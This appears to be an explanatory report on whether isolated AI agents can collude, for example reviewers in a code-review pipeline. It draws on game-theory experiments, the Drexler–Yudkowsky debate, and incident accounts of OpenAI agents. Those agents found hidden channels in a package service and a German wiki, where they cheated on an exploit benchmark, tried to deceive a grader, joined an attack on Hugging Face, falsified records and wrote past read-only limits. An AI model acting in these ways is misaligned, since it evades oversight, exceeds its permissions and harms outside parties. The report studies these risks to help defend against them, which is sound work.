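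A hint sometimes fixed the problem. When the prompt placed the model in Nottingham with a local partner, the model chose Saturday night in nearly every run, and the score rose to 4.74 out of 5. The same hint did not help with the list of places, but when told to choose the option most unlike the others, almost all the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two OpenAI models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option anyway. Both models are fairly weak by current standards, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

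The first-option habit failed here because the researchers shuffled the list between runs. In a pipeline that gives every reviewer the same list in the same order, the habit would produce a match. An operator who wants independent choices should shuffle the list separately for each reviewer.

Focal points can also work when the players' interests partly conflict. In another of Aharon and colleagues' games, two players each decided which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agreed, the chosen player received the disc's value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, did about as well as a strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. Both players would like more discs, but both can see who is nearer to each one and can use that to agree.

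### Choosing the same action or different roles

Being alike can be a handicap when agents need to do different things. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games without messages. Each model saw a table of rewards and was told that its partner was running the same model. The paper scored results from −1, the worst possible joint result, to 1, the best. A score of 0 matches the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

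The two commercial models did well in nearly every game. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored perfectly in five of the seven types of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other 11 models were much smaller, with 1 to 14 billion publicly available weights. Many did fairly well when both copies had to choose the same action to get the best result. When the copies had to choose different actions, several models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, because both copies reasoned the same way and made the same choice.

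Sinishaw and colleagues say these failures happened because nothing would lead one copy to act differently from the other. However, the copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and a capable model that knew its number could use it to divide the roles. The experiment does not establish whether the commercial models did this.

Coordinating was harder in groups than in pairs. With two teams of two or three agents and two possible actions, only two of the small models scored above the equilibrium in the game that rewarded similar choices, and only slightly. With three possible actions, nearly all scores fell below it. The researchers left the commercial models out of these tests because of the cost, so larger groups of capable copies might do better.

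Copies can divide roles if they have names and each can say who should do what. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) used simulated robots that had to travel to different goals on a grid. For example, robots R1 and R2 might both want goal G. R1 is 3 steps from G and 5 from the alternative, H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If R1 takes G, the team finishes in 8 steps, and if R2 takes it, the team finishes in 5. Each robot's copy of the model separately named the robot that should get G, so the copies had to give the same answer rather than choose different roles.

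Five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and Gemma 4 12B agreed in 99.0%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate, 60.6%. The robots already shared a lot of information, because they had exchanged their rankings of the goals once beforehand and all had the same table of distances. Copies in a review pipeline would find it much harder to divide up a task in this way, legitimate or not, if they had neither names nor a shared description of the team.

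### When a copy's choice is evidence about another's

In all the matching games, the players want the same thing. The *prisoner's dilemma* adds a temptation to betray the partner. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms and offer each a reward for testifying against the other. Staying silent means cooperating with the other suspect, and testifying means defecting. Suppose each suspect gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other does, so two suspects who both reason this way get 1 point each instead of 3.

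Suppose the other suspect is a copy, certain to reason the same way. The two will then either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1 point each, which seems to favour cooperation. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. It fits *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. In *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its choice causes. A suspect can't affect the other's choice, so under this theory it should still defect, even against a perfect copy.

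A pipeline's designer needs to know which decision theory the agents follow, but doesn't need to settle which theory is right. If two reviewers both skip their tests and don't report it, they are colluding against the shop by cooperating with each other. Isolating them would not prevent this if each reviewer treated its own silence as evidence that the other would stay silent too.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, built a theory for agents that are similar without being identical. Let b be the probability, as one agent sees it, that the other will make the same change of strategy. If two agents are cooperating and one considers defecting, cooperation is stable when

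3 ≥ b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5,

which means that b is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, defection is stable when 1 ≥ b × 3, which means that b is at most 1/3. With b at 0, the theory gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. With b at 1, it requires whatever would be best if everyone did it.

The theory also gives an upper limit on how far a group can fall short of the best result that identical strategies can achieve. If every pair among n agents has similarity b, each agent loses at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the gap between its highest and lowest possible rewards. At a similarity of 95%, this limit is 5% for a pair and 37% for a group of ten, so the guarantee is much weaker for larger groups even when every pair is very similar.

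Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the dilemma once. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight defected essentially every time. The researchers then gave the models a score from 0% to 100% for how similar they were to the other player. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, its peak, but never at the highest scores. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose more or less at random throughout.

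The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. They rarely mentioned the total benefit to both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and used it to calculate the expected reward. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason that the other player decided independently, as causal decision theory assumes.

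Kundu and colleagues assigned these scores without measuring anything. In later tests, Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that reflected only random noise. Three models cooperated to some extent when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. So a few words about similarity in a prompt, even false ones, can change whether some models cooperate.

Hiding such statements should therefore help more in the dilemma than in simple matching games, where telling a model about its copy made little difference. An agent in a matching game already has no reason to betray its partner, whereas in the dilemma, knowing that the partner is a copy can be the whole reason to cooperate. But agents may work out the similarity for themselves. When Kundu and colleagues let models read another model's answers and reasoning, the models consistently judged it to be very similar to themselves, and they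 cooperated more reliably than when they were given similarity scores calculated by the researchers. This is another argument for keeping reviewers from reading one another's reasoning.

More capable models may be more open to this kind of cooperation. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models expressed more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. But attitudes in a questionnaire are weaker evidence than behaviour. Cooperation also dropped in Kundu and colleagues' own tests when a game had more than two players.

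### Conventions and public signals

Agents can also coordinate through a convention, a habit that works because everyone follows it. Programmers expect to find a project's instructions in a file called README, and models trained on their work have learned to look there too. Overlapping training data probably also helps explain why Ballestero and colleagues' mixed pairs of models agreed so often.

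Researchers disagree about how often models form new conventions by playing together rather than repeating old ones. Critics of one experiment asked a model about the game and argued that its answer showed prior knowledge. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) pointed out that the model had described a game between two fixed partners, who should repeat the first choice that works. In a large population, that strategy would lead different pairs to settle on different choices, preventing a common convention. Knowing the solution for two players therefore would not explain how a whole population came to agree.

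Isolation can only prevent coordination that depends on contact between agents. *More than Independent* (2026), a study of copies of a model sharing a wiki, distinguishes *precedent*, which is what other copies have visibly done, from what stands out to a copy before it has seen anything from the others. A designer can hide precedent, but isolation doesn't remove a preference that every copy acquired in training. Agents might also hide messages in text they are allowed to write, but this requires a channel, and copies agree less well on an exact hiding scheme than on simpler targets.

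A public signal can help agents coordinate even if they never observe one another. Sinishaw and colleagues use a game in which two agents both want to match but prefer different options. If both choose A, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 2, and if both choose B, the reverse. If they don't match, neither gets anything. In the equilibrium where each randomises separately, they often fail to match and average 1.2 points each. If both instead see the same coin toss and choose A on heads and B on tails, they always match and average 2.5 points each. Neither can gain by ignoring the coin while the other follows it.

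Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. The signal may be public, like the coin, or it may give each player a separate recommendation. Either way, following it must be each player's best choice, given what that player has seen and assuming the others follow it too. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to stop.

The three reviewers could use a public signal, such as a change's reference number, to coordinate against the shop. Suppose each wants to approve 10% of faulty changes and reject the rest to avoid suspicion. If they choose the 10% independently at random, all three will approve one faulty change in a thousand on average. If each approves only the faulty changes whose reference number ends in 7, all three will approve one in ten.

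The shop could hide the reference number, but every reviewer still has to read the change, and almost any feature of it could serve as a signal. To coordinate, the reviewers would also have to arrive separately at the same rule for using the signal, such as "approve when the number ends in 7". They would need a focal point or a habit from training to do so, because there are countless other rules they could choose. The games that Sinishaw and colleagues tested had no shared signal, so they don't show whether current models could do this.

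### Repeated play and tacit price collusion

Coordination is easier when agents meet repeatedly and can see what the others did last time. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on the same street can keep prices high without speaking, which is called tacit price collusion. Each can see the other's posted price, and each knows that if they undercut the other today, the other will cut their own price tomorrow.

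The stations' incentives form a prisoner's dilemma in which charging a high price is cooperating and charging a low price is defecting. A station using *tit-for-tat* starts with a high price and then copies its rival's previous move. A station using a *grim trigger* keeps its price high until its rival undercuts it, then keeps it low permanently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes both among the fixed strategies that its models play against in repeated games. To follow either strategy, a player only needs to know the other player's past actions.

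Suppose both stations use a grim trigger, and the game continues after each round with probability d. With the same rewards as before, staying high earns an expected 3 / (1 − d) in total. Undercutting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + d / (1 − d) in total. High prices are therefore stable if

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − d) + d,

which means that d is at least 1/2. If both stations know which round is the last, the argument for high prices breaks down. Nobody can punish a price cut in the final round, so both should cut then, and so a threat in the round before is empty, and so on back to the start. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) sets up both situations for language models, with some games of fixed length and others that continue at random.

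Competition authorities care about coordination without communication because separate companies may use similar AI agents to set prices. According to Ballestero and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a US antitrust official, has argued that a company's AI governance is mature only if somebody asks whether its tools help it coordinate with competitors.

In the shop, a reviewer might learn that the writer approves its work whenever it approves the writer's. Each would then have a reason to go easy on the other, even if they never exchanged messages. Starting every review in a fresh context makes this much harder, because an agent that doesn't know about earlier rounds can't reward or punish anyone for them. This fits Cahyono's result that, once the reward had stopped, wiping both agents' memories ended their collusion. But the fresh context must also leave out the record of who approved what, or the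 agent can learn the history from it.

### Could designers keep more capable systems from colluding?

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued since 2019 that designers can get reliable answers from very capable AI systems without trusting any of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he revisits the argument and says that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Drexler proposes that some systems suggest answers or plans while others, with different training and opposed tasks, look for faults. A deceptive answer then succeeds only if the critics go along with it. He lists six conditions that make this more or less likely:

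| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can hardly see |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | The systems lack this shared knowledge |

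Drexler argues that the conditions in the right-hand column are practical and often useful for reasons other than preventing collusion. A team that wants good answers will seek several proposals and a variety of critics, and a team that wants stable results will run a fixed model on each problem with no memory of the last. Several of these choices also make tacit coordination harder. For example, an agent that makes only one decision cannot be threatened with later punishment, and focal points are less reliable when agents have different histories.

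When Drexler returned to the subject in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such a design would fail against systems much more intelligent than people. He thinks that if 20 such systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is arrogant for designers to expect to hold them to the worse outcome. He argues that each system could model how the others probably reason and cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return, but that people couldn't join because they can't model the systems well enough.

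Yudkowsky thinks the systems would not need similar goals to gain from a deal. They would gain something unless their goals were exact opposites, which he doubts present training methods could produce. The shop, for example, could reward the writer for approved changes and a reviewer for every fault it finds. Both would gain if the writer left a trivial fault for the reviewer to find and the reviewer then approved the rest, even though their interests seem opposed.

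Drexler answered that he claimed only that some arrangements can prevent collusion, so one failed arrangement does not refute him. To reject the whole approach, a critic would need something closer to a theorem. He also objected to treating every capable system as an agent with goals of its own. He conceded that designers must sometimes count several copies of a system as a single source of information.

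Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but he questioned whether they could do anything important enough to protect people from stronger ones. He also saw a danger in the method itself, because AI systems that watch one another for deception have to think about other minds and how to deceive them. He would rather build a system that has no reason to think about either.

The experiments bear on only part of this dispute. To deceive the shop without communicating, the reviewers would each have to want the false approval, expect the others to want it too, and choose matching actions. The focal-point studies test only the matching, with agents that were told to match. When two models both name Paris, that doesn't show they would agree to deceive anyone. Matching also takes little skill when the only options are to approve and to reject, so the main reason isolated reviewers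 don't approve bad work together is that they don't want to.

Reviewers will find it harder to match each other's answers if the shop demands a detailed explanation as well as a verdict. Even if each reviewer would choose the same false explanation 70% of the time, all three would give it only 34% of the time. The focal-point experiments are more informative about this case, but none of them involved lying.

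Kundu and colleagues' tests come closer to measuring willingness, because a player had to give up a possible private gain to cooperate. But that cooperation harmed nobody outside the game and broke no instruction, so a model that cooperates with its copy for points might still refuse to join that copy in approving dangerous code.

The evidence partly supports both sides on the narrower question of whether separated systems can predict one another. Matching fell when the models differed, and small models coordinated badly in teams, which favours Drexler. Yudkowsky can point out that the two strongest models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* solved many of the games that the weaker ones could not. His argument also concerns systems far more capable than any in these experiments, so the failures of these models are weak evidence against it.

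The shop can improve its own pipeline without settling the dispute. Its three reviewers are copies of the same model, and it merges a change when two approve, so it meets Drexler's first three conditions for easy collusion. Using different models would change one of these conditions. Requiring all three approvals would change another, because a single reviewer that refused could then block the merge.

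## Do isolated agents find channels their designers did not intend?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep fully isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

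### A package service that became a message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Each ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but they all downloaded software tools through the same internal package service, which did not keep its users apart. An agent that looked could see what the others had downloaded, even before any of them tried to send a message.

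Many agents had been given an impossible task by mistake, and these agents often started looking for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Such programs are included because it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. After hours of work, one agent decided that its task could not be done and left a request for ideas where other users of the service could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

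More agents joined as OpenAI started new batches on July 10 and 11. By July 13 they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The board's storage held about 1.2 million entries, but most were pieces of some 6,000 files, each of which the agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of parts. About 63,000 entries were separate messages, and METR thinks the unclassified entries include a few thousand more messages and a few hundred more files.

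Other agents had started exchanging messages elsewhere in the same service five hours before the main board began, and its founder didn't know about them. Agents had also left messages in the service in June. OpenAI erased those on July 6, when it replaced the service with a fresh copy after heavy agent traffic caused an outage. New agents started on the evening of July 7, and within a day some of them were communicating through the replacement. Erasing the messages had not closed the channel, because agents could still write where other agents could read.

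### What the agents did together

Agents with the same task sought each other out and formed what they called "exact task teams". The board's founder gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the newer agent.

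The agents' largest joint effort was based on a wrong conclusion they had all drawn from the same document. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the string, so they thought they couldn't simply submit it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed immediately. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days to deceive the grader they expected, and they sent tens of thousands of messages without correcting the mistake.

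The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, since the agents hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 participants and classify their stated reasons for joining. Ninety-seven participants mentioned the grader and 21 mentioned helping other agents (some mentioned both), although METR did not have time to check these labels closely.

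Although separated, these agents were willing to act together against their instructions, which the matching games in the previous section could not test. They often noted that the attack was outside their task, but very few held back for that reason. Some gave up their own chances of passing so that others could learn about the grader. One agent still had a very large budget left when others pressed it to end its run for the group's benefit. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

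It is unclear how far this willingness extends to other models, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily.

### How much the investigators could see

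OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates and could remove confidential details, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions without a note. The investigation covered the period up to July 13 and left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, as well as a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also could not question the main model.

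METR traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimates that, within those dates, the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the board's traffic. However, about 7% of the agents' records contained entries the agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

A bigger weakness is that AI agents did most of the reading. METR gave about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, to copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. According to METR, the readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, and the reader's summary did not make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that the readers lied but was not confident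 that it would have noticed.

METR believes the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent could not have done alone. That seems likely for some projects, such as experiments in which one agent ended its run so that others could see what happened next. But nobody ran the same test with a working barrier between the agents, and most of the agents stopped suddenly on July 12 for unknown reasons, so we can't tell from this incident how much the board improved their chances of cheating successfully.

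### The German wiki

A second case became public in September. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 2026) described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites, mostly on DSEwiki, a German wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents had the much more ordinary task of looking up facts on the web under time limits. They had plenty of time for the first question but sometimes only about a minute for each later one, so answers that other agents had already found were valuable.

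These agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, but they found a way to write using their read access. They made their first successful edit to DSEwiki on May 24, and initially posted lists of useful links. On June 16 activity jumped, and agents began addressing one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. When a moderator started deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

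Von Arx and colleagues could see the posts but not the reasoning behind them, so they had to infer a good deal, including that the agents belonged to OpenAI. They based this on the names the agents used, the servers they wrote from and repeated visits to the wiki by addresses linked to the company. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

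It is less certain that OpenAI noticed the activity in June and stopped it. The evidence is that addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21 and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*) that by early September OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks, but this doesn't establish what they knew in June. Von Arx and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the web task was part of training or testing.

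They believe that these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI also called the two incidents unrelated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, sees a connection because agents on the July board began their messages with "zz". METR's simpler explanation is that the July board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so names starting with "zz" came first, and the founder had seen one. Both groups could easily have found the trick on their own, since it solved a practical problem in each place.

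The published counts for the wiki differ mainly because they cover different things. The figure of 18,000 posts appears to include all the sites that Von Arx and colleagues found. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 for DSEwiki alone, and Seetharaman and Satter's "more than 15,000" is a lower bound for the same wiki. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) assigns all 18,000 to DSEwiki, probably by mistake. It also counts 3,700 names that the agents gave themselves.

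Every total is probably too low. DSEwiki permanently records only edits above a certain length, so some deleted pages are lost. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had counted at least 12 more affected websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding others.

### A quiz with no agreed meeting place

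In both incidents, agents could browse a list of what others had written. It is harder to explain how they came to look in the same place. *More than Independent* tests this step in a game based on the German wiki. Copies of a model take a four-question quiz, with each question about the share of workers in a US state who have construction jobs. The true answers are random numbers, so no model can know them from training. Each copy's private notes contain two of the four answers. In every round, half of the copies have the answer (the holders) and the other half need it (the seekers).

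The copies have separate conversations but share a wiki with no search function and no list of pages. In each round, a copy may write on one page and then read one page before it answers the question. It can open a page only by typing the exact title. The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and do not mention that the other players are copies. To cheat, a seeker has to guess the title under which a holder has posted the answer, so the title must be a focal point, meaning one that both would choose without discussing it. The *collusion rate* is the share of seekers' turns in which the seeker reads another copy's posted answer and gives it as its own.

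| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

All five models colluded more in larger groups, but the size of the increase varied widely. Among the Qwen models, this was mainly because holders posted their answer at different rates. Holders running Qwen3-8B posted it in at least 86% of rounds, and those running Qwen3-32B in at most 7%. The researchers don't know why the models differ so much.

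The wiki also spread wrong answers, because some seekers posted guesses. In groups of 16, Qwen3-4B seekers gave another copy's wrong number as their answer 22% of the time. Even the holders, who had the right answer in their notes, answered incorrectly 12% of the time. The rate was 0.8% for holders in the Qwen3-8B groups, where seekers rarely posted guesses. An unplanned channel between reviewers could do the same harm as showing them each other's verdicts.

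### Why larger groups collude more

Let q be the chance that any one holder has posted the answer under the title a seeker opens, and let h be the number of holders. If the holders act independently, the chance that all of them have failed to post there is (1 − q)ʰ, so

chance that the seeker finds the answer = 1 − (1 − q)ʰ.

Suppose each holder posts under the obvious title with probability 0.5. With two copies there is one holder, and a seeker that looks under that title succeeds 50% of the time. With eight copies there are four holders, and the seeker succeeds 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, of the time. The success rate rises because there are more holders and the seeker needs only one of them to have posted under that title, even though each copy is no more likely to cheat.

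Adding agents to a group makes success less likely when they all have to make the same choice, but two agents can communicate through a message board even if a thousand others never find it.

The formula also shows why the rate can level off. Suppose 60% of seekers look under the obvious title and the rest choose titles that nobody else uses. The rate is then 30% with two copies and 56% with eight, and it can't exceed 60% however many copies join.

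The researchers measured these probabilities in games with two copies and used them to predict the rates in larger groups, allowing for seekers that ignored an answer or copied a wrong guess. For groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies of the five models, the predictions were typically within 1 to 2 percentage points of the measured rates. A designer could therefore estimate the risk for a moderately large group by testing just two copies.

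### When agents can see what others have done

The predictions were too low for most models in groups of 32 or more. With 128 copies, the predicted rates were 79% for Gemma and 75% for Qwen3-8B, but the measured rates were 93% and 87%. In groups that large, a copy that opens a popular page sees what many others have written there, and this precedent can change what it does next.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with Gemma. The researchers looked at copies that had to read a page before they first held an answer. In games with two copies, 20% of these copies went on to post their answer. When the researchers secretly placed a page from a real 64-copy game on the wiki beforehand, 63% did, close to the 67% in the 64-copy group. Everything else was the same, so the page must have caused the increase.

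Gemma's copies apparently posted more because they took the placed notes as a sign that posting was normal, rather than to return a favour. Notes containing the answer that the copy had needed raised posting to 42%, while notes giving figures for a different state raised it to 65%. The wording also mattered, since the same figures without surrounding sentences had no such effect.

Precedent worked differently in Qwen3-8B. In pairs, some of its copies opened a page, found only their own note, and then stopped using the wiki when they needed an answer. In larger groups, a copy nearly always found another copy's note, and the share that stopped using the wiki fell from 23% to 1%. Adjusting the prediction for this brought it to 86%, almost exactly the measured rate. The researchers found this explanation only after seeing the prediction's error, so it is less certain than the result for Gemma.

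On the July board, the habit of setting up personal inboxes arose through both separate invention and copying. When the main listing grew too long to read comfortably, one agent created an inbox and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first inbox. Later agents copied what they saw. One called it a "new convention" in its reasoning and set up its own inbox, which collected 124 entries.

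### Forbidding contact and mixing models

To find out whether the rule against sharing made a difference, the researchers ran 14 models in groups of 16 with and without it. Taking the rule away raised the collusion rate in eight models, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in four. (Without the rule, passing on an answer is arguably just teamwork, so "collusion" is a loose term there.)

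| Model | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B (repeat run) | 62% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was able to coordinate but did not do so when the rule forbade it. In games with two copies, the ban on sharing stopped it from posting even when the researchers removed the ban on using other copies' answers. For Gemma, the rule may have backfired by suggesting the idea of sharing, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

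The near-zero rates of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are harder to interpret because both models rarely opened or edited the wiki even when nothing forbade it. The game therefore provides little evidence of what they would do with a channel they had reason to use. Overall, more capable models did not collude more. The July agents, however, knowingly acted outside their task and had much stronger reasons to do so, since many could not pass honestly. A model might follow a rule in a short quiz but break it after days of work on an impossible task.

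Mixing two models made it harder for agents to choose the same page title. Gemma wrote "Construction Employment Share" after the state's name in 76% of its titles, while Qwen3-8B most often wrote "construction occupation share". Two Gemma copies would choose the same title 64% of the time and two Qwen3-8B copies 30% of the time, but a Gemma copy and a Qwen3-8B copy would match only 5% of the time. Seekers therefore found answers mostly on pages written by their own model, and the mixed group worked much like two smaller ones.

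All 11 mixtures of Gemma and Qwen3-8B had a lower collusion rate than the weighted average of the two models' separate rates. Sixteen copies of Gemma colluded 73% of the time, and replacing half with Qwen3-8B lowered this to 60%. But 16 copies of Qwen3-8B colluded only 58% of the time, so a team that started with Qwen3-8B would have gained nothing by adding Gemma.

Mixing models would also help much less where agents can browse. In the game, a copy that chooses the wrong title finds an empty page and never learns about the others. Agents could list the entries on the July board, and copies of two different OpenAI models used it.

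Gemma's copies colluded more often when they were told that the other players were copies with the same weights than when they were told that the others were instances of the same agent. The difference in collusion rate was 18 percentage points with four copies, but less than 5 points with 16 or more.

The researchers tested the largest groups only with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the game has one kind of question and a wiki without listings, so the exact rates don't carry over to a review pipeline. The reasoning behind the formula still applies whenever one successful contact is enough.

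### Separate contexts and shared writable state

Every agent in these cases had its own context. OpenAI's agents each ran in a separate sandbox, and the copies in the quiz each had a private conversation. They could communicate because they had *shared writable state*, meaning stored information that one agent can change and another can later observe. A package store, a test database and a public wiki are examples.

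A designer can check that agents have separate contexts by reading what the software gives each one when it starts. Checking for shared writable state is much harder, because the designer has to consider every service the agents can reach while they work. The shop's three reviewers may each begin with nothing but the code change and still test the refund button in the same database. If the first reviewer creates a customer called "double refund, reject", the other two can read its verdict in the customer list. The first reviewer could also influence the next one unintentionally, just by leaving two refunds in the order history, much as the July agents first noticed one another through ordinary downloads.

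The shop could give every reviewer a fresh copy of the database and delete the copy after the review. For services too large to copy, it could give reviewers read-only access. It would have to test that restriction, because OpenAI's web agents had only read access and still managed to write.

The relevant group is also larger than three agents. If the shop reviews a thousand changes at once and all the reviewers download tools from one package service, 3,000 agents share a place where they might exchange messages, and by the quiz's arithmetic only a few need to write there. Messages can also outlast the agents that wrote them. METR found that a later group of agents discovered the July board and adopted its method for signing messages, so starting every review in a fresh session does not help if the shared storage persists.

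## Can separated agents be questioned or rewarded so that false agreement fails?

An operator that has closed the channels between two agents can also test them by questioning them separately, as police do with two suspects. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) formalised this idea in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. In an *interactive proof*, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier has limited time but can choose its questions at random.

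Ben-Or and colleagues gave the verifier two provers. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questions start, they cannot send each other messages or see each other's questions. Ben-Or and colleagues separated the provers for a cryptographic purpose. Earlier proofs that revealed nothing except the truth of the statement relied on unproven assumptions about which calculations are hard, and separating two provers made those assumptions unnecessary. The paper also showed that using more than two provers gives the verifier no further power.

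### Checking a formula with two questions

*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) describes a simple test for two provers who claim that a logical formula is satisfiable, which means that some choice of true or false values for its variables makes every clause true. The formula has m clauses, each with three variables, such as "A or B or not C". The verifier picks a clause at random and asks one prover for the values of its three variables. It then asks the other prover for the value of one of those variables, also chosen at random. The provers pass if the first prover's three values make the clause true and both provers give the same value for the shared variable.

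Suppose the formula can't be satisfied. The second prover sees only the name of a variable, so its strategy amounts to a fixed list of values, one for each variable. (It could choose among several lists at random, but that can't beat always using the best one.) Whatever the list, it makes at least one clause false, and the verifier picks such a clause with probability at least 1/m. The first prover must then either give values that leave the clause false or change at least one value from the list. In the second case, the verifier has at least a one-in-three chance of asking about a changed value. So

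chance of exposing the provers in one round ≥ (1/m) × (1/3) = 1/(3m).

With 100 clauses, each round has at least a 1 in 300 chance of catching lying provers. After 3,000 rounds, their chance of escaping detection is less than 1 in 20,000. This holds even if they talk between rounds, because the 1 in 300 minimum applies to each new pair of questions.

If the provers can talk during a round, the test is useless. The second prover learns which clause the verifier chose, the two agree on values that make that one clause true, and they pass every time. A single prover that answered both questions would pass for the same reason.

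A simpler way to prove that this formula is satisfiable would be for the provers to write out the values for the verifier to check. Two provers become useful when a proof is too long to read. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. MIP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a verifier can check by questioning separated provers, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. NEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long. For a problem 100 symbols long, the written proof could have 2^100 steps, and the verifier could still check the claim without reading the proof.

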